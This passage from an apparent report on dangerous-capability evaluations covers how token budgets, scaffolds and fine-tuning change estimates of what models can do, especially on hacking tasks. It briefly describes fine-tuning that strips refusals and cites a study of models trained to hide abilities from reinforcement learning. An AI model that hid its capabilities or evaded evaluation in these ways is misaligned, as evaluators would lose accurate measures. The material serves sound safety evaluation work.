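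For TerminalBench, the blog post's starting point is closer to normal practice. The benchmark limits time instead of tokens, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that models use about 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, but the median limit is only 15 minutes, so a standard run on most tasks probably stops much nearer 1 million. Published limits for SWE-Bench Pro vary similarly, from 50 to 250 turns, or about 473,000 to 16 million tokens.

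AISI doesn't say whether the 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. Its figure for mathematics and academic questions, about 22%, looks relative, because the average FrontierMath score rose by 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure is relative too, the average software score rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

Readers of other evaluations often can't tell how large an inference budget produced a score. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no cost limit, and 34 did not state how many times the model attempted each task.

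### What a flat curve can hide

The choice of scale partly explains why MIRI claims that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens while AISI's curves rise. If every doubling of tokens adds 3 points, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but each additional token still adds less than the one before. MIRI's trend line also joins the averages of the ten top-scoring models in each band of token use. Different models can appear in different bands, so the line does not show what any one model would gain from a larger budget.

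One model's curve may be flat because the test kept it from using its tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, models solved the task in about 69% of runs. Another 31% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 0.3% ended because it had used all 30 million tokens. Raising the cap further would therefore have made almost no difference to these runs, but a better scaffold might have gotten the model to try something new.

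An evaluator can also divide the tokens among several fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole cap with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
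| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

HealthBench had the flattest curve and gained the most from fresh attempts, which raised the score by 28 points using the same number of tokens. An evaluator who saw only the flat curve might have wrongly concluded that the models had reached their limit.

Some of that gain is probably grading error. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as successful if it scored above 0.38, the median. Another AI model assigned the scores, and its errors were large but about equally often too high and too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out in the average, but they don't cancel when only the best of ten runs counts, because one score that is too high can pass the task whatever the other runs score. This problem is much smaller for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted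 only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

Neither a larger token cap nor fresh attempts helped much on SWE-Bench Pro. Together, the two results are better evidence of a capability limit than either alone, though they still come from one scaffold. Fresh attempts also need enough tokens to make progress. Splitting the budget across attempts began to help at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

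Fresh attempts generally helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse when the budget was split across several attempts, presumably because they could use one long run well. An evaluator who still divides tokens as they did for older models may therefore elicit less than they could from a newer one.

### Hacking tasks

Results on hacking tasks matter most for safety because a low score on them may be used to argue that a model is not dangerous. In the March 2026 study with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks (which would be about six in a suite of 71) only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

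AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found larger gains on longer attacks. It compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

The 59% must be a relative increase, because 59 percentage points on the 32-step corporate network would be 19 steps, and the best single run completed only 22. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, which a 59% gain would raise to about 15.6. On the second network, a simulated industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps.

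That study found no plateau, but in the later data on the corporate network, the curves of two models flattened. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability after a few steps, while Claude Mythos Preview had little left to gain because it had already completed most of the attack. Since a slope near zero could mean either, an evaluator also has to report the level of the curve.

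AISI also estimated that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million on its capture-the-flag tasks increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also made the trend in horizons about 60% steeper among models released over the past year. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller cap, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, though the earlier estimate covered a longer period. A forecast based on the low-budget trend could therefore predict that models will reach a danger threshold later than they actually do.

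The trend is steeper because newer models get more from additional tokens on these tasks. The correlation between a model's release date and the slope of its curve was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve. It was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The claim that fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do is well supported for hacking and mathematics, but much less so for medical and academic questions.

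Larger token budgets may help less in software engineering than in hacking. METR found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only modestly, and AISI cited METR's results as a reason for caution in generalising from its own hacking tasks.

### Knowing when an answer is right

The success curve gives a model credit for any right answer it submits, which can exaggerate what a user would get, especially when the model receives feedback that the user could not provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from its usual level to the cap added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, feedback made little difference, with gains of 11.9 points with it and 11.4 without.

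Turning off the feedback removes only part of the advantage, because a model that submits eight answers still gets credit if any of them is right, while a user would have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, another model chose among several answers and recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks, so users may not need expertise to choose well.

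Crediting the agent when any of its answers is right errs on the safe side for an evaluator who wants an upper bound, because a user who has to choose one answer without feedback will probably do no better with the same agent. Using a single scaffold may lead the evaluator to underestimate what the model can do, because another actor might have a better one. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve.

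### How many tokens a task needs

A fixed budget affects some tasks much more than others. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and for each one found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The minimum rose with the time a skilled human would need, roughly as

tokens = a × (human time)^b,

where a is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. By this formula, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones for which evaluators most want an upper bound.

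AISI says an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task. If the figure is 3 million, a 20-hour task should need between 24 million and 60 million. This is consistent with the minimum of 30 million tokens that models needed for The Last Ones. The human times are rough, though, since AISI's earlier study of the same network estimated 14 hours instead of 20.

The formula fits very long tasks less well. AISI says that a week's work takes billions of tokens, but the formula gives only 40 million to 120 million for a 40-hour week. AISI may have been thinking of typical runs instead of the ones that used the fewest tokens. The formula may also underestimate the tokens needed for long tasks, because it leaves out tasks that no agent solved, and many of those may need more tokens than the agents had.

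The token budget is only one limit on what a model can do. If it were the only one, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens should have let models do tasks at least 20 times as long, but the best models' 80% horizon rose only sevenfold. The comparison is imperfect because the formula describes the success that uses the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success in 80% of runs. Still, it suggests that many of the remaining failures at 50 million tokens had causes other than the budget.

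### Tests that run for days

Newer benchmarks allow much larger inference budgets than AISI's caps. In *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to recreate each of 25 programs without seeing the original code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests that the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

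According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run after 4% of its spending, and the evaluator would probably have concluded that the model could not do weeks-long projects.

Models still failed some tasks when given large budgets. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026 with a solve rate of 56%, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model still failed on the most complex programs. These failures are better evidence of a limit than failures at $10 would be, at least for that scaffold. The limit may not last long, since *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

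Even MirrorCode's budgets were sometimes too small. *Links for 2026-04-12* (Axis of Ordinary, 2026) quotes Epoch AI's preliminary results, in which models were still making progress on harder tasks when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly have solved the hardest task it discussed if given more tokens.

The main study then allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. Epoch AI's public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through.

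MirrorCode may overstate what models can do on unfamiliar programs, because its targets are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on some that did, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of the results.

FrontierML, a benchmark that the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, varies the budget in dollars. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose* (2026) reports that agents attempt 21 long tasks with $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data:

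| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | not reported | 29.6 |

Opus 5.5 gained about 10 points per tenfold increase in spending, and its curve had not begun to flatten at $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about 3 points per tenfold increase. The measured gap between them therefore grew from 20 points to 29, although neither model had changed.

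FrontierML doesn't isolate the effect of inference spending, because agents can also spend their money on training. In 28% of runs, they trained a model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. Every agent also had the same 12-hour limit, so the results don't show what an agent could achieve with $200 and more time.

*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, gives some evidence on the effect of more time. It covers 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve the training of a small language model. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Its best result, reached after 8.7 days, was 82%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 19% to 36% in about six days, while Muse Spark 1.1 went only from 7% to 8% in nearly four days.

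These comparisons are less controlled than AISI's because the models ran for different lengths of time and the company lists the best result for each. But a one-day test would have shown only about half of what Fable 5 eventually achieved, and nearly all of what Muse Spark 1.1 did.

### Choosing a budget and predicting beyond it

Evaluators can't run every test for nine days, so they need a way to decide when to stop. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at each of three budgets. At $5 per run, one run succeeds, so the cost per success is $50. At $20 per run, five succeed, and the cost per success falls to $40. At $60 per run, six succeed, and it rises to $100. The $20 budget is therefore the most economical. In AISI's and Irregular's data, the cost per success also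 fell and then rose as the budget increased.

The budget with the lowest cost per success understates what a model can do. In the example, the sixth success appears only at $60. An attacker targeting one particular network may be happy to pay $100 instead of $40. Cost per success is useful for estimating what ordinary criminals would find worthwhile, but an upper bound for a determined actor requires testing with a budget well above the one that minimizes that cost.

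AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether additional tokens still let a model solve new tasks. It is also developing ways to predict results at large token budgets from runs with small ones, though it lists whether this is possible as an open question.

The straight lines on a logarithmic scale suggest that scores at larger budgets may be predictable from scores at smaller ones. On FrontierML, Opus 5.5 gained 7 points when its budget rose from $10 to $50. Extending that line to $200 predicts a score of 58.4, and the actual score was 58.8. This check covers only one model on one benchmark, and only a fourfold increase in budget.

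Predictions further beyond the cap are more sensitive to chance. In the earlier example, the score rose from 47% to 50% over the last doubling. With 355 runs, the slope would be estimated from the roughly 11 runs that succeeded during that doubling. If these successes were independent, the 95% range for the slope would be about 4 to 16 percentage points per tenfold increase, so the predicted score at ten times the cap could be from 54% to 66%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together and the slope may change beyond the cap.

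An evaluator also can't base a prediction on an older model's slope. Newer models have steeper curves on hacking tasks, so the prediction would probably be too low.

Extrapolating from small budgets is hardest when no model can finish the task below some minimum budget. On The Last Ones, no attack was completed at 10 million or 20 million tokens, so extending that curve would have predicted zero complete attacks at any budget. Evaluators can instead extrapolate from the number of completed steps, which was already rising at 10 million tokens. But some steps are harder than others, and a model that keeps completing more of them may still get stuck on one near the end.

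## Experiments that improve tools, prompts and scaffolds

Extra tokens help an agent little if its scaffold doesn't give it the information it needs. In its study with Irregular, AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. To measure the effect of changing the scaffold, researchers keep the model's weights fixed and vary the tools, the instructions or the program that runs the agent's loop (which many papers call a harness).

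### METR's estimate from 2024

In March 2024, METR published an early experiment of this kind, meant to show how much safety margin evaluators should add for improvements others might make. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a small web server, with 500,000 tokens per task. Scores had stopped rising by that point, so the token limit probably wasn't limiting the agents' scores.

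In a basic scaffold with only a command line and Python, the raw pretrained model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore improved performance about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR then gave the June version tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and take the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

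The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, and if the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5. The result is therefore compatible with no gain or with a gain of 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for agent work, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

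METR said its estimates might be too high because it had favoured tasks that its agents sometimes solved, which exaggerates differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, which may make OpenAI's post-training look more valuable than it was. But the estimates might also be too low. Dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more easy improvements for others to find. METR could also fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, and it left many obvious techniques untried.

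Scaffolds can also make a model perform worse. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built on the LangChain library, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's basic scaffold did. An evaluator who used either agent would have underestimated GPT-4, perhaps without noticing.

Later models have often gained much more than 8 points. For example, a few days of work substantially improved o1-preview's performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

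### Expressing gains as training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks and 29 on SWE-bench Verified are hard to compare, because a point may be easy to gain on one test and difficult on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Let C be the computation used to train a model, and let C′ be the computation it would take to train a model that does as well without the improvement as the first model does with it. Then

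CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test without a calculator and 50% with one. If it would have needed five times as much training computation to reach 50% without the calculator, the calculator's CEG on that test is 5.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They calculated the gains from published results, and many of their figures are minimums, because they could see only that a small improved model had beaten a larger unimproved one. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Four examples show how the costs differ:

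| Improvement | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times as much |
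| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | No change |

When an improvement needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training computation, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. A hacker with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford the smaller amount. Getting the same benefit by training with five times as much computation would cost $250 million. These figures leave out labour, which is the main cost of scaffold work.

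A CEG applies only to the test that produced it. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions but brought no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also didn't know how much several improvements would add when combined, or whether the gains would be the same for larger models. The range of 5 to 20 is therefore useful as a warning, but an evaluator can't use it to correct a current model's score.

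A better scaffold can also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of them in both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. An attacker who found such a scaffold could make about a hundred times as many attempts for the same money. But the effect depended on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, switching scaffolds made some models more accurate and others less.

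### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace ran a controlled comparison on GAIA in 2026. The questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is a single loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result.
- **Planner-actor-rater** has one instance of the model write a plan, another carry it out, and a third check the answer and send it back if it looks wrong.
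- **Planner-executor** has the model write a plan without using tools, then starts afresh with the plan as its instructions.

Each model had three attempts at 139 questions in each scaffold, which makes 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. On the 86 harder questions, the success rates were as follows, leaving out runs that failed because of a software fault in Anthropic's web tool:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap (points) |
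|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

An evaluator who used only ReAct would have scored Opus 20 points below GPT-5.5, but with planner-actor-rater, Opus scored 6 points above GPT-5.5. ReAct was not short of computation. Averaged over the five models, it produced the most text and made 22 tool calls per attempt on these questions, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds.

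The 28-point gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points if the runs with the software fault count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. Those two shared the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about one point. Most of the gap could therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. The cause matters little to an evaluator who wants to know how much a poor setup can hide, but it matters to one deciding what to fix.

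With the same tools, Haiku did 26 points better with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini did 11 points better with planner-executor. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best scaffold for one model suits another. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so even the best scores in the table are probably below what the models could reach.

### Simple fixes on hacking tasks

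Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, has tested how far modest effort can raise scores in computer security. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. Google DeepMind had reported a success rate of 29% and suggested that models had little skill at exploiting flaws. The best earlier result was 72%. Palisade's agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks it attempted, or 95%.

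These figures come from different models, so the whole difference is not due to elicitation. Palisade's results for GPT-4o alone are a better guide:

| Setup with GPT-4o | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 26 |
| Original scaffold, up to ten attempts | 43 |
| Improved scaffold, up to five attempts | 79 |

Repeating the original setup ten times added 17 solved tasks, and a better scaffold with half as many attempts added another 36. The original scaffold cut the output of every command to 500 characters and showed the model only its last five actions. Turtayev and colleagues raised the limit to 3,500 characters, showed the full history, installed software the model had tried to use, allowed more turns and added a planning step. When they removed these changes from their best agent one at a time, it solved at most eight fewer tasks each time. The improvement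 came from many small fixes of the kind an evaluator finds by reading failed runs. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that explores several lines of action at once, did no better.

The models had probably seen part of the benchmark in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without doing the work, it got nine tasks right, although seven of them looked straightforward. But GPT-4o had the same training when it was tested in the weaker scaffold, so memorisation explains the high final score better than it explains the improvement.

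### Paying outsiders to compete

Petrov and Volkov report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) that the InterCode work took about five weeks. To rely less on any one team's ideas, they proposed offering prizes and letting outsiders compete to get the best performance from AI. Palisade tried this in March 2025 at a contest with 20 hacking challenges, about 400 registered teams and $7,500 in prizes.

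Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One of those four took its builders about 500 hours, while another took 17 hours of adapting existing tools and adjusting prompts. Palisade's own agent from the InterCode project solved 14. An evaluator who relied on that agent alone would have reported 70%, when others could reach 95%. The extra hours made no visible difference to the score, but a better agent could have solved only one more challenge.

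In a larger contest later that month, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges. Palisade's lightly adapted version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, solved only five, after solving 19 of 20 in the first contest. About two-thirds of the new challenges required the agent to work with external machines, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. A reader who saw only the second score could easily have blamed the model rather than the scaffold.

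Prizes bring in only the people who choose to compete. Palisade invited nine security startups to the first contest, and none accepted. Only two teams entered agents in the second. To run such a contest on an unreleased model, a developer would also have to give the competitors access to it.

Ready-made scaffolds already help novices. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people who had eight hours and used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult, but anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve them. Newer models probably account for part of that change, but novices now also benefit from the elicitation work of the company that wrote the software.

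### Agents that stop early

A scaffold also affects how much of its budget an agent uses. This matters most on optimization tasks, where the agent can always try to improve its result and has to decide when to stop. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for generating poems that a hidden judge would like, and it could request a limited number of scores from the judge. When the limit was higher, the agent used a smaller share of it.

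Performance roughly doubled when the researchers both told the agent that very high scores were possible and had the scaffold pass the agent's notes to a fresh copy of the model whenever it tried to submit. Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its budget, the agent spent much of the remainder rescoring instructions it had already tried. So when an agent stops improving with most of its budget unspent, an evaluator should try changing the scaffold before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

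### AISI's protocol and the problem of overfitting

Results like these are hard to compare when every team uses its own methods. AISI therefore wrote a protocol for elicitation experiments, in the form of a checklist. Researchers who follow it establish a baseline against which to measure each change, choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also check that information about the test tasks has not leaked into their development material. They fix egregious failures, make sure that the model can use its tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

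Researchers then report their results in a common format, including what did not work. This saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments. It also helps readers judge an upper bound, because they can't tell how many methods a team tried if it reports only its final setup. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of expertise, skill with models and access to computing power.

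The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, draws on AISI's protocol in its own guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- Two to five items for exploring by hand how the model behaves.
- About 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings.
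- About 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished tuning.

These proportions are only a starting point, and a small benchmark leaves few items for the final score. Reserving 30% of AISI's 71 hacking tasks for that score would leave 21 tasks. If a model solved about half of them, the 95% margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 21 percentage points.

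This split, like the separate development and test sets in METR's 2024 guidelines, guards against overfitting, or tuning too closely to the development tasks. Overfitting can happen by chance alone. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompts, each with a long-run success rate of 50%, and tries them on 40 development tasks. If luck affects each prompt independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 65% on those tasks but only around 50% on new ones.

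Software can now search through far more scaffold variants than a person can. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a method in which an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrites the scaffold's code, using the scores and records of earlier versions, while the model stays the same. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports that a similar search raised test scores by an average of 10.9 points over a plain scaffold across six benchmarks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a score of 72.3% on its development tasks after about 1,000 runs, but 62.0% on the test tasks of the same benchmark, where the original scaffold scored 53.0%. A second, independent search reached 58.6%. Quoting the development score would have made the gain look much larger than it was on the test tasks.

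When an evaluation is used to argue that a model can't do something, the main danger is overestimating how thorough the elicitation was, rather than inflating the score, which would make the model look more capable. An evaluator who watches the development score rise and then level off may conclude that little remains to gain, when the changes suit only the development tasks. The same scaffold may fit the dangerous task as badly as Palisade's Claude Code agent fit the second contest.

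Attackers have less reason to worry about overfitting. Someone who wants to break into one network can spend months adapting a scaffold to it, and it doesn't matter if the result is useless elsewhere. A score on held-out tasks estimates how well a scaffold handles new problems, so it may understate what an attacker could achieve on a chosen target.

### Whether scaffold gains are shrinking

Scaffolds might add less as developers increasingly train their models to work as agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) calls this hypothesis "Post-training ate the harness". Under this hypothesis, models now learn in training to plan, run and debug programs over many turns, so scaffolds no longer need to make them do so. In the paper's tests on machine-learning tasks, a hand-designed search procedure helped weaker models, while stronger ones did as well or better in a plain loop.

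Scores on software tasks seem to support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. High scores leave less room for differences, but this explains only part of the narrower range, because the best scaffold eliminated about 30% of the worst one's failures for the older model and only 16% for the newer ones. The comparison is loose because the survey lists six scaffolds for the older model and only three for the newer ones.

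In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR also checked whether commercial scaffolds would beat its own. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. GPT-5 appeared slightly worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold, but the difference was not significant. METR noted that companies build these products mainly for people who check in on the agent's work, whereas METR's test agents work alone. It thought small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might help moderately.

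In *AgencyBench* (2026), by contrast, Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's own general scaffold, though the test covered only ten scenarios. Both findings could be right if METR's scaffold was a better starting point, since the gain depends on how good the original setup was.

Scaffolds may, however, still matter a great deal on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between scaffolds did fall, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions there was no such decline, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison by Hu and others that found a similar split. More capable models gained less from scaffolds when fixing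 software issues but more on open-ended work.

An elaborate scaffold may also hold a strong model back. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a weaker model scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold. Switching to Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points in a minimal scaffold but only 6.1 in Claude Code, which is more elaborate. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay at least as important as they are now.

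The two readings are largely compatible. As models improve, the scaffold matters less for tasks that developers train them for, but it still matters for harder and less familiar tasks. An evaluator would claim inability only on tasks that the model fails, and many of these are unlike what developers train for. The narrowing on software repair is therefore weak evidence that the elicitation gap is small for dangerous tasks.

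Training can also make a model perform better in one scaffold than in others. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a method, Polar, that trained the same model in different scaffolds. The model gained only 0.6 points in its developer's scaffold but 22.6 points in Codex. It had presumably learned to work in the developer's scaffold before this training, and its low initial score in Codex was a poor measure of what it could do. An evaluator who uses only one scaffold can underestimate a model in the same way, so it is worth running the hardest tasks in both the developer's scaffold and a minimal one.

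## Experiments that fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which better tools and prompts do not, so it can improve the model in ways that instructions often can't. It can stop the model from refusing, or correct habits, such as giving up early, that persist despite instructions in the prompt. It can also build skill in a narrow field, because training can use thousands of examples while a prompt has room for only a few.

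Refusals are the easiest of these to change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals by accident. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers can also fine-tune an open-weight model to perform better at harmful tasks. An open-weight model's refusal is therefore almost no evidence about what others could get it to do. Fine-tuning can remove refusals more easily than it can add new skill, and an upper bound on what the model can do depends mostly on how much skill it could add.

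### Training on examples and training on results

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce examples of good work, so it can teach a procedure the model would never have tried by itself.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but it can strengthen only what the model already does successfully some of the time. Suppose that a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and that a training run gives it 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks. The chance that the run contains no success at all is

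(1 − 0.0001)^6,400 ≈ 53%.

If a model rarely succeeds at a task, an evaluator who runs reinforcement learning only briefly would probably see a flat score, even though a longer run or a few worked examples could have raised it. Reinforcement learning can also fail if the model avoids its best strategies. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning kept their abilities hidden, but that training on supervised examples quickly recovered those abilities.

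### Tuning through a service or with the weights

Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and hosts the result. The developer decides which training methods to offer, and it can reject the data or withdraw the tuned model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, built an AI agent that inspects the training data, the original model and the tuned one, then scores the job's risk before anyone deploys the result. A check like this may stop an attacker, but it would also stop an evaluator who wanted to train the same dangerous skill, unless the developer made an exception.

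Someone with the weights can use any training method for as long as they have the hardware, and nobody inspects their training data. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model through a restricted service may therefore fail where that person would succeed.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks the levels of access that developers could give evaluators. At the lowest level before release, evaluators can only query the model. The middle level lets them fine-tune it on unfiltered custom data, and the deepest level also lets them define the reward used in training. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do because it can bring out behaviour that queries miss.

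Outside evaluators often get only the lowest level. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as capable as possible at dangerous skills in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

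The researchers envisioned an attacking team with strong machine-learning skills, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. On RAND's scale, a criminal group would not have that budget, but a state operation could afford it.

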